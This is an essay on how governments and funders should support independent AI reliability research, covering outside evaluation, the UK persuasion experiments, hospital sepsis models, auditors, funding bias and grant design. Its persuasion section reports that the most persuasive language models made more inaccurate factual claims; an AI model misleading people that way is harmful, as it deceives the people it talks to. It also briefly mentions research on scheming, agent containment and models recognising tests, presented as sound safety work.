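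Spending on AI can't yet replace spending on people. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Someone still has to choose the question and notice when the answer is wrong. Universities have plenty of people who can do that, but they have often lacked engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues listed the skill of running large clusters as one cause of the compute divide, since a doctoral student working alone rarely has it. Coding agents can supply some of that skill cheaply, as the Stony Brook verification tool suggests.

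Falling compute prices help most with research that can wait. A better conformal method is nearly as useful a year later, and so is a careful replication of a company's result. Finding a flaw in a newly released model is more urgent, so a group that wants to look for one has to pay current prices. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, so a university team that waited a year for prices to fall would have been too late.

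## What does independence add, and what threatens it?

Company labs have access to their models earlier than outside researchers and have far more computing power, so they could measure most properties of those models more accurately than anyone else. Less accurate measurements by outside researchers can still be worth funding, because a developer has a stake in the results of its own tests and decides whether anyone else sees them.

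Selective publication can mislead readers even when everyone at the company is honest. Suppose a safety team tries ten training methods that do nothing, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. The chance that at least one method appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the team writes up only its successes, readers can't tell a lucky result from a real one. An outsider who repeats the test on the published method has only a 5 per cent chance of getting another false success.

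Medical researchers have measured how much selective publication can distort the evidence. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared published trials of 12 drugs with the American regulator's files. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials in the journals appeared successful, compared with 51 per cent in the regulator's files. The comparison was possible only because drug companies have to send their trial results to a public body, whereas AI companies keep their own records of what they tried.

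Independence adds much less when anyone can check a result. A machine-checked proof is as good from a company as from a professor, and outsiders can rerun most experiments on open-weight models. Independence matters more when a claim rests on private data or on a choice among many possible tests. Outsiders have biases too, since an academic who finds a dramatic failure in a famous chatbot will probably get a better publication than one who finds nothing. But outsiders and developers gain from different results, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than two reports from the same company.

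### Political persuasion

UK AISI's largest published experiments on people concern persuasion, a subject companies have written few papers about. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Institute staff worked with researchers at several British and American universities. The British science ministry and a Leverhulme Trust fellowship paid for the work, and the team used the public supercomputer Isambard-AI.

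Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The team compared their final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

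A 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later.

The table gives the main results on what made models more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues report them.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
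| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among the drafts. This made an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build a model this persuasive without any company's permission. Tailoring arguments to individuals hardly helped, though it has caused much more public alarm.

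The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the team told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a large Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. With every effective method combined, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed, and about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

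UK AISI's comparison of the two versions of GPT-4o is the best evidence here for outside measurement. The newer version was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two were about the same size, so the difference presumably came from the later stages of OpenAI's training. OpenAI could have made this comparison before releasing the update, and it knew what had changed, while UK AISI couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. But a company has little to gain from announcing that its new version is more persuasive and less accurate. Few people would trust its ranking of a competitor's model either, and UK AISI could compare models from several companies.

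The participants were paid volunteers and were not representative of the British population, though reweighting them by age, sex and education barely changed the results. A larger doubt is whether people will argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes unless they are paid. The team published its code and aggregated data but kept the conversations private, so outsiders can check the statistics more easily than the fact-checking.

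### Hospitals and patients

A seller's figures and outside measurements conflict more clearly for software that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released such a model in 2018. It reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

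Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside tests of the model at 11 sites, covering 922,754 patients, and found a score of 0.65. At one hospital the score was 0.54. Epic had trained its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and a model fitted to one hospital's patients and practices may do badly at another. The review largely confirmed Epic's figure for a different tool, which predicts when patients are about to deteriorate. It found a score of 0.79, and Epic had reported 0.80.

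Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that dealt with earlier criticisms of its method. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at four health systems after each had tuned it on local records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. This time the results supported the company's figures, which gives hospitals more reason to believe them.

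The score doesn't show how often the alarm is false. At a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 18 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed it. The model would catch 11 of them but also flag about 4 per cent of the other 982, or 39 people, so most of the 50 flagged patients wouldn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues measured this because they wanted to know whether hospitals could use the model, which is a different question from whether it ranks patients well. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

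Hospital and medical-school researchers did this work using records that Epic's customers held. The work is stronger evidence for the value of outside measurement than for the value of public funding.

UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, helped pay for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The study gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the others used any source they liked. When researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. The study shows that a near-perfect score on a medical licensing exam, a common claim about such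 models, predicts little about how well they will help a patient typing questions at home.

A test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026 points the same way, with weaker evidence. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as the product's first independent safety evaluation. Three doctors had judged how urgent each of 60 written cases was, and the team presented every case in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of true emergencies, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It also overestimated the urgency of 65 per cent of non-urgent cases, so a more cautious setting alone wouldn't fix both errors. No real patients took part, and 960 answers about 60 cases carry less information than answers about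 960 separate cases would. OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The test measures what may happen when people use the product for a decision they will obviously want help with, but it doesn't refute a claim by the company.

### Shared tests and hired auditors

Outside measurements are much more useful if other people can repeat them. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, and anyone can use or modify it for free. A test in Inspect has a dataset, a "solver" and a "scorer". For medical triage, the dataset would hold the written cases and the doctors' judgements. The solver would give the model each case, perhaps letting it ask questions or look things up first, and the scorer would compare its answer with the doctors'. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting. Inspect also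 logs each exchange, so someone who doubts a score can read how the model reached its answers.

METR, the non-profit evaluator, replaced its own testing software with Inspect. Anthropic built Petri, a free tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, on top of Inspect. A separate collection, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made versions of well-known tests so that university groups don't have to program them again. This is a more modest contribution than a new theory of alignment, but companies and outsiders both use it. Any one company could have written such software, but its rivals might have hesitated to rely on it, whereas a government institute has no competing model to promote.

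Inspect makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't fix a poor set of questions or give researchers the access they need to test an unreleased model.

Demand for outside checks is about to grow. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But an Illinois law signed in July requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier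 AI* (2026).

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they check accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. AI auditors have few agreed rules of that kind. If the auditor and the company choose the tests themselves, a pass may mean only that the company did well on tests it expected to pass.

Companies have little reason to solve this alone. A good test is expensive to develop, and once it is public, competitors benefit without paying. A demanding test may also embarrass the company that wrote it, and regulators and customers would have reason to distrust a test designed by the company being tested. Public funding suits this work because the whole industry needs good tests and no single firm can capture much of their value.

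Some of this work is under way at NIST, the American standards agency. In May 2026 it announced six task groups for its AI consortium, which had grown to more than 280 organisations. One group is to draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use, and another is to identify open questions in AI evaluation. But outsiders have had trouble judging what the consortium has achieved since it began in 2024. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

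### Company money in public programmes

A public programme that depends on companies for money or computing power may lose some of the independence that justified it. For example, OpenAI has donated to the Alignment Project, a fund run by an institute that also tests OpenAI's models. British safety researchers will also depend on Nvidia for much of their computing power if it fulfils its pledge.

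OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The timing supports this, because expert reviewers had already assessed the proposals when the gift increased the number that the institute could fund. OpenAI also concedes that company labs have no comparative advantage over outsiders in many useful kinds of research, which is a surprisingly strong argument for independent work, given that the company could have claimed otherwise.

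The statement can't cover influence on later decisions. An institute that hopes for another gift has a reason not to annoy the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. Grant criteria can also favour companies without anyone intending it. AISI judged applications partly on "actionability", and a panel that looks for results people can act on may prefer work that suits how today's labs build models. The awards to economists and theorists suggest this effect was not strong.

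The best evidence on funding bias comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funding source. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the treatment worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They were no worse than other studies on the usual checks of study design. A sponsor can choose a weak comparison treatment or a convenient outcome measure and still run a careful trial, so a reader who examines only the methods may miss the bias.

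AI research allows many similar choices. A company can compare its safeguard with an old one, or report the benchmark on which it does best. But nobody appears to have done an equivalent review of research on AI reliability. Gnewuch and colleagues compared how often people cited company-funded AI papers, but did not examine whether the papers' conclusions favoured the sponsor.

The medical evidence applies most directly when a company pays for a test of its own product. A drug company that funds a trial of its drug wants a particular answer, whereas OpenAI gains little from one result in complexity theory over another. Company money is therefore a much smaller problem in the Alignment Project than it would be in UK AISI's testing of models. A public body could accept gifts for open research and still refuse them for its evaluations.

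### Losing staff

Governments also depend on a small number of people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a company's claims. Companies and the new non-profits want to hire the same people. UK AISI lost Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and other alignment staff to Resolution.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant made Resolution a serious competitor for staff. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It pays well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, but doesn't try to match the shares that frontier labs give employees. A university group with an average Alignment Project award would struggle to compete for the same staff.

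Much of the research may go faster as a result. Resolution can hire quickly and buy a lot of computing power, and its staff will still work on alignment outside the companies. But the government loses its own ability to judge such work. At UK AISI, Irving was "part of the government", as he told 80,000 Hours. A minister who wants to know whether to believe a developer's safety report can ask someone at Resolution, but can't direct that person to spend a month on it.

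Resolution is independent of AI companies for now, but one foundation provides all its funding. It hopes to raise money from several sources later, and thinks a lot of new philanthropic money may come through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock-market listing. Donors whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI company would have an interest in that company's success. Their grants would still have value, but private philanthropy would be a less certain way to avoid company influence.

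Movement between companies and government also has advantages. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British government, where few officials had such experience. A rule against such moves would have kept him out. Moves in the other direction are a harder problem, because a government tester who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to soften criticism of its models. Publishing the testing methods and assigning several reviewers to each report would help, because less would depend on one person's judgment.

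### Political pressure

Governments can put pressure on the researchers they fund, and the US government recently has. NSF terminated grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation and disinformation (NSF, 2025). It said it would not support work against misinformation if that work "could be used to infringe on" Americans' protected speech. Researchers could not appeal these terminations to the agency.

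The misinformation grants were a small part of a much larger cut. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Many concerned access to science education for under-represented groups. Nearly two dozen dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, or a scholarship scheme for cybersecurity students. The cancelled work also included research on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

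Even a few terminations can do damage here, because company labs publish little on misinformation and are unlikely to fill the gap. An American researcher who wanted to repeat the British persuasion experiments would also have to wonder whether checking the accuracy of a chatbot's political claims might count as combating misinformation. Some applicants will choose a safer topic, and the studies they didn't propose won't appear on any list of cancelled grants.

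In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order to reinstate about $324 million in cancelled grants to University of California researchers from three agencies, including the NSF. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court thought the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint. The ruling concerned diversity and environmental justice, so it's unclear how much it would help misinformation researchers. A separate lawsuit over about 1,600 terminated NSF grants, worth more than $1 billion, was still going ahead in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). A doctoral student can't wait that long for a salary, even if the court eventually rules against the agency.

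NIST changed its instructions to research partners instead of cancelling their grants. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its consortium's research agreement and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the administration's directive on bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. In May 2026 NIST publicly dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, widened its purpose to include promoting American AI, and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

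A new name needn't change the research, and much of the consortium's agenda is still about reliability. But it is awkward to combine promoting a country's AI industry with testing its products. Britain has also narrowed its institute's work. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias is another subject that company labs leave largely to universities.

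Officials can also keep a topic while changing whom the research serves. One of NIST's six task groups will work with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. The group aims to help intelligence analysts use those models with confidence.

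## What should funding agencies pay for, and how?

A funding agency that wants better grounds than politics for choosing topics can consult several published lists of research priorities. These lists are useful records of what experts consider important, but they are less useful for deciding what needs public money, because an important problem can be a poor choice for a grant if companies are already working on it.

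### What experts recommend

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank whose researchers earlier predicted which topics companies would neglect. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025.

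Respondents gave each area up to 5 points each for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. That sum was realistic, since the NSF spent roughly as much on its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards. The team multiplied the two average scores, so the highest possible result was 25.

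| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
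| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The two lowest-ranked areas cover mathematical theory about how training arrives at a particular network. The areas closest to conformal prediction, verification and randomized smoothing ranked 35th, 54th and 65th, so the experts did not rate the universities' most distinctive work very highly.

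The exact ranks mean little. Four people rated the top area's tractability, but only three rated its importance. If a fourth person had rated its importance a neutral 3, its score would have fallen to 19.1 and it would have tied for fourth place. Two of the fifteen areas listed as most promising also averaged below 4 on tractability, although O'Brien and colleagues say that all fifteen averaged at least 4 on both questions.

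An average can also hide disagreement. Twelve people rated "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", the area closest to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and gave it a middling average score of 13.06. They disagreed about it more than respondents did about any other area, so the score comes more from a mix of high and low ratings than from a shared lukewarm view. An agency that can fund a few risky projects might reasonably prefer such an area to one that everybody considers fairly good.

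Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked, including the one on robots and every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Company labs leave several of these subjects largely to universities, so an agency that just followed the ranking would miss some of the best candidates for public money.

The $10 million figure also puts expensive work at a disadvantage. Respondents rated access control for AI systems 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years for security problems of this kind. A later paper by the security company Irregular, RAND and others found a similar pattern. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, Irregular's summary of that paper, lists shared resources, ways of assessing security, and incident response plans as the most cost-effective priorities. The most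 important priorities tend to need large-scale government action or deep technical research.

### Where the lists agree and conflict

Other lists are unranked, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee of scientists drafted it, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it at a conference and in writing. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. This idea is helpful to funders, though it is meant to encourage cooperation rather than to decide who should pay.

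The UK AI Security Institute's alignment agenda aims to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The institute arranged its questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and told applicants that longer sections were not more important. It also welcomed ideas outside the agenda and referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. An agenda this open can attract ideas that officials would not have thought to request, but it does little to steer academics away from what companies already do.

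The US government was more selective. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with US CAISI and the NSF. The White House (2025) named much the same subjects in its research priorities for the 2027 budget. In an IAPS commentary, O'Brien welcomed the plan but wanted it to include other high-priority work, such as research on interactions between several AI systems, especially where industry neglects it.

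All these lists include ways to monitor or control AI systems that may not behave as intended. The lists conflict most clearly on adversarial robustness, which is one of only three subjects in the American programme, while the IAPS respondents ranked robustness to small perturbations 65th and defences against jailbreaks 51st. On interpretability, the survey results support both sides. Checking and applying existing methods ranked 13th, but analysing features and circuits, which is closer to what company interpretability teams have published, ranked 60th.

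DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) turned the Action Plan's three subjects into specific challenges for university-led teams. One challenge is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, without access to its internals. DARPA drew on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and it plans to update the challenges every six months.

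Participants from 13 countries also revised the Singapore document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on open-weight models that are nearly as capable as closed ones, on models that recognise when they are being tested, and on checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. Societal resilience, previously a short part of the chapter on control, now has its own chapter. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to update their survey continuously, but it does not appear to have been repeated.

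### Five tests for a proposal

An agency still has to decide which proposals on an important subject need its money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government that federal research should favour, among other things, work that companies have no commercial incentive to prioritise or publish. Including publication is sensible because a company may do valuable research and keep the results to itself.

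An agency can ask five questions about a proposal. The first is whether a company would fund the work anyway and let others see it. The others are whether the applicants have enough access and computing power, whether the answer will still be useful when the grant ends, whether many parties could use it, and whether people would trust it less if it came from a company.

The table applies these tests to three invented proposals. A score of 2 favours public funding, 1 is mixed and 0 counts against it. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another reader might score several a point higher or lower.

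| Test | Guarantees for a medical triage tool | New training method for frontier models | Replicating developers' safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies would not fund or publish it | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Access and compute are available | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer will outlast the grant | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Many parties can use it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Its credibility depends on independence | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 8 |

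The triage proposal concerns a tool that sorts patients by urgency and uses conformal prediction to guarantee that the categories it suggests include the right one 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee fails if the patients change, but a team could try to prove a weaker one that still holds. Suppose the new patients differ from the old ones, but no event (such as a score above the tool's threshold) becomes more or less likely by over 5 percentage points. The suggested categories must then still include the right one at least 85 per cent of the time. This is easy to prove, but it is difficult to find out from hospital records whether 5 points is a realistic limit. If the limit is really 30 points, the guarantee falls to 60 per cent and the tool may be useless.

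This work requires the tool's outputs and a hospital's cooperation, both of which a university can get. The mathematics would also apply to the tool's successors. The work scores only 1 on the first test because sellers already want their products to work on new patients, though they don't necessarily want to prove that they do. It scores 1 for independence because anyone can check a proof, but the hospital measurements are more believable if the seller didn't make them.

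A new training method to make frontier models less deceptive is a poor candidate for public funding, even though the subject is important. Companies already work on it, as Anthropic's study of automated researchers showed. A university could try the method on an open-weight model, but only a developer could find out whether it works on a frontier model. The developer would also run its own tests before adopting the method.

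A small change to a proposal can improve its score a lot. For example, the Alignment Project funded Silverstein and Ganguli to work on a more predictable training procedure. A theory of why the procedure works could outlast any particular model, and the team could develop much of it without frontier-scale compute.

Replication scores as high as the triage project, but for almost the opposite reasons. Few companies will pay outsiders to publish evidence against them, and the value of the work depends heavily on who does it. Feasibility varies by claim. Any group with a few GPUs can check whether training on good advice reverses emergent misalignment in an open-weight model, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its measurements of Claude Mythos 5's internal state without the company's help.

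Adding the scores conceals this problem. If a company refused to provide the access that a replication needed, the total would drop only from 8 to 7, yet the team could not begin. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by multiplying, so that a very low score for tractability pulled down the whole result. But multiplying all five scores here would be too strict, because a theorem that anyone can check gets 0 for independence and may still be excellent value. It seems better to treat access and compute as a condition and the other four tests as reasons for or against funding.

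Even that condition can do harm if reviewers apply it mechanically. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other wants to study a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news business. Reviewers will reasonably find the English project more feasible, but if they do so every time, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

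The same could happen to research on failures in real use. Academics have published little on the subject, partly because they lack the records, and a panel that insists on seeing the records first will keep funding laboratory benchmarks. An agency could first pay for a few months of preparation, enough to negotiate a data agreement with one hospital and find out whether its records are usable, and then decide on the main grant.

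The five tests don't cover how much the answer matters or whether the applicants are competent. An agency needs something like the IAPS importance score to judge importance and reviewers to judge the applicants.

### Choosing an instrument

The tests also help an agency decide how to pay. An ordinary grant to a university team suits the triage project. A replication may need a prior agreement with the developer and staff who can start within days.

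| Instrument | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator grants | Questions that take years and need no special access | Slow to award, and researchers may choose what companies already study |
| Mission programmes | Work whose parts have to fit together | One mistaken idea can waste much of the budget |
| Staff in government institutes | Tests of unreleased models, advice to ministers | Staff leave, and ministers can narrow the subject |
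| Compute and model credits | Groups that have people but too little hardware | Credits don't pay salaries |
| Negotiated access | Claims about closed models | Companies can refuse or attach conditions |
| Prizes | Results that anyone can check | Entrants bear the cost of failure |

Most serious projects on frontier models need more than one of these kinds of support. AI Forge is meant to combine a mission programme with access to frontier-scale compute and models, which DARPA says it will provide to university researchers. If it does, professors will not have to negotiate alone with companies that have little reason to reply. DARPA's guide for applicants describes this access only in general terms, so it is unclear whether teams can inspect the companies' best models or only query them.

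O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could also obtain access by offering tax incentives to companies that submit models to independent evaluation, or by encouraging companies to waive fees for researchers with little money. A government can bargain once on behalf of every grantee, which takes much less effort than having sixty teams bargain separately.

The case for employing experts directly is strongest when the government itself needs an answer, because a university grant produces papers, which may not help an official who has to decide within days. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its report found that the US government lacks the ability to verify frontier labs' claims, and respondents worried that relying on industry for expertise made regulatory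 capture more likely.

Agencies should promise compute credits in instalments and let teams spend them late. The price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so a team that will need a fixed amount of routine work from a model in year two would waste most of its money by buying it now. Waiting doesn't help with the newest models, whose prices can stay high because each release offers more ability rather than the same ability for less.

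Prizes have received less attention, though the Action Plan calls for "AI Hackathons", which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts. Prizes work well if a computer or a simple rule can determine the winner. An agency could offer money for a machine-checked proof, or for the first reproducible case in which a widely used safeguard fails. The agency pays nothing for failed attempts and doesn't have to guess in advance who will succeed. Honest medical advice is a poor subject for a prize because no simple rule can identify it.

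AI has also changed who is likely to win prizes. If a problem has an automatic checker, a company can run thousands of agents on it, while a doctoral student has limited credits. The agency might then pay for a useful result from a firm that could have afforded the work without the prize. That may be acceptable if the agency mainly wants the proof, but it is a bad way to support a university department.

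### Seven months from call to award

The Alignment Project took about seven months from its call for proposals to its awards. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, DeepMind would release about 17 models during a funding round of similar length.

That comparison is a little unfair, because several releases were variants and the pace was unusual even for Google. Slower trends give a better idea of what changes between application and award. If the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.6-fold in seven months. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that would have cost £45,000 in model usage when the team applied costs about £10,000 when it wins. Some planned experiments therefore become outdated, and others become much cheaper. A sensible grant lets the team change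 its models and reallocate the savings without asking permission again.

The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund has a faster timetable. The institute says it shortlists within two to four weeks of an application. Applicants then usually spend about two weeks improving the full proposal with a member of its staff, and the institute decides within another four weeks. The intended total is about ten weeks at most, though it may take longer in practice. At its autumn rate, Google would release five or six models in ten weeks. The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on agreed milestones, which could be awkward for a small non-profit with no reserves.

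Faster grant decisions would shorten only part of the wait for results. A university might need seven months to win a grant, three to hire a researcher and twelve to finish the work. Cutting the decision to ten weeks would save about four and a half of those 22 months, or a fifth. An agency could save more time by paying a few teams in advance to replicate whatever claims turn out to matter. Those teams could start the day a developer published a result, as an existing institute can.

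Competitions also use up applicants' time. Assuming each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent one working week on the first form, together they spent about 17 years of work. More than nine tenths of them got no funding. Salmon (2026) reports in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

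UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) wants to cut its grant processing time by at least half by 2031. In September 2026 it announced eight measures, including limits on applications to popular calls, quick rejections by its own staff, and wider use of a system in which applicants review one another's proposals. It will also concentrate the money for government priorities on larger and longer awards.

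Each of these has a drawback. Salmon points out that if a funder limits how many applications a university may submit, the university has to hold its own competition, possibly with less experienced judges. Fewer and larger awards mean fewer decisions but make each one matter more. For AI reliability, long awards work better for funding people than for funding plans. A team that can count on five years of salaries can adapt as the field changes, but a detailed five-year plan for testing particular models would be out of date within months.

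AI could read proposals even faster, and a network called CRANE has already tried it. In a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, CRANE used an AI tool to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected strongly. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had promised to redo the review, which would presumably use up much of the time the tool had saved.

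UKRI's own plan is more careful. The agency will first run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made. Even if the AI kept all 60 winners of a past competition, its true rate of wrongly rejecting winners could still be as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Larger samples would narrow that range.

Such a trial also treats the earlier human decisions as correct, and more data can't fix that weakness. According to the American Institute of Physics, a July 2026 White House report argues that peer review tends to disadvantage bold ideas from individual researchers. An AI that imitated past panels perfectly would reject the same ideas. The report recommends "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer put forward an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject, and an NSF directorate is testing them. An agency that lets AI sort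 its applications would need something similar even more.

### Should companies pay instead?

Companies create many of the risks and have far more money than the funding agencies, so a taxpayer may wonder why the public should pay for reliability research. Public grants can also displace company spending. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a company would have done the same work, a £1 million grant adds only £400,000 of research on average. That probability is very hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what the company would have done, and applicants and companies both have reasons to understate it.

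DARPA says that industry underfunds AI Forge's challenges because they lack immediate commercial payoff. The challenges include secure "sandboxes" to contain AI agents and ways to correct an agent while it is running. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption, so a company that wants to sell agents has a large commercial reason to solve the same problem. Eight of these companies also helped to agree on the challenges, and companies have an interest in recommending work they would like somebody else to pay for.

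DARPA's case is stronger for the specialised parts of the programme, such as an agent that can move between levels of classified information without leaking any, because few customers need one. DARPA also hopes that early public work will make companies more willing to invest later. That would be a success, but a programme that measured its success by later company spending could end up choosing topics companies already liked.

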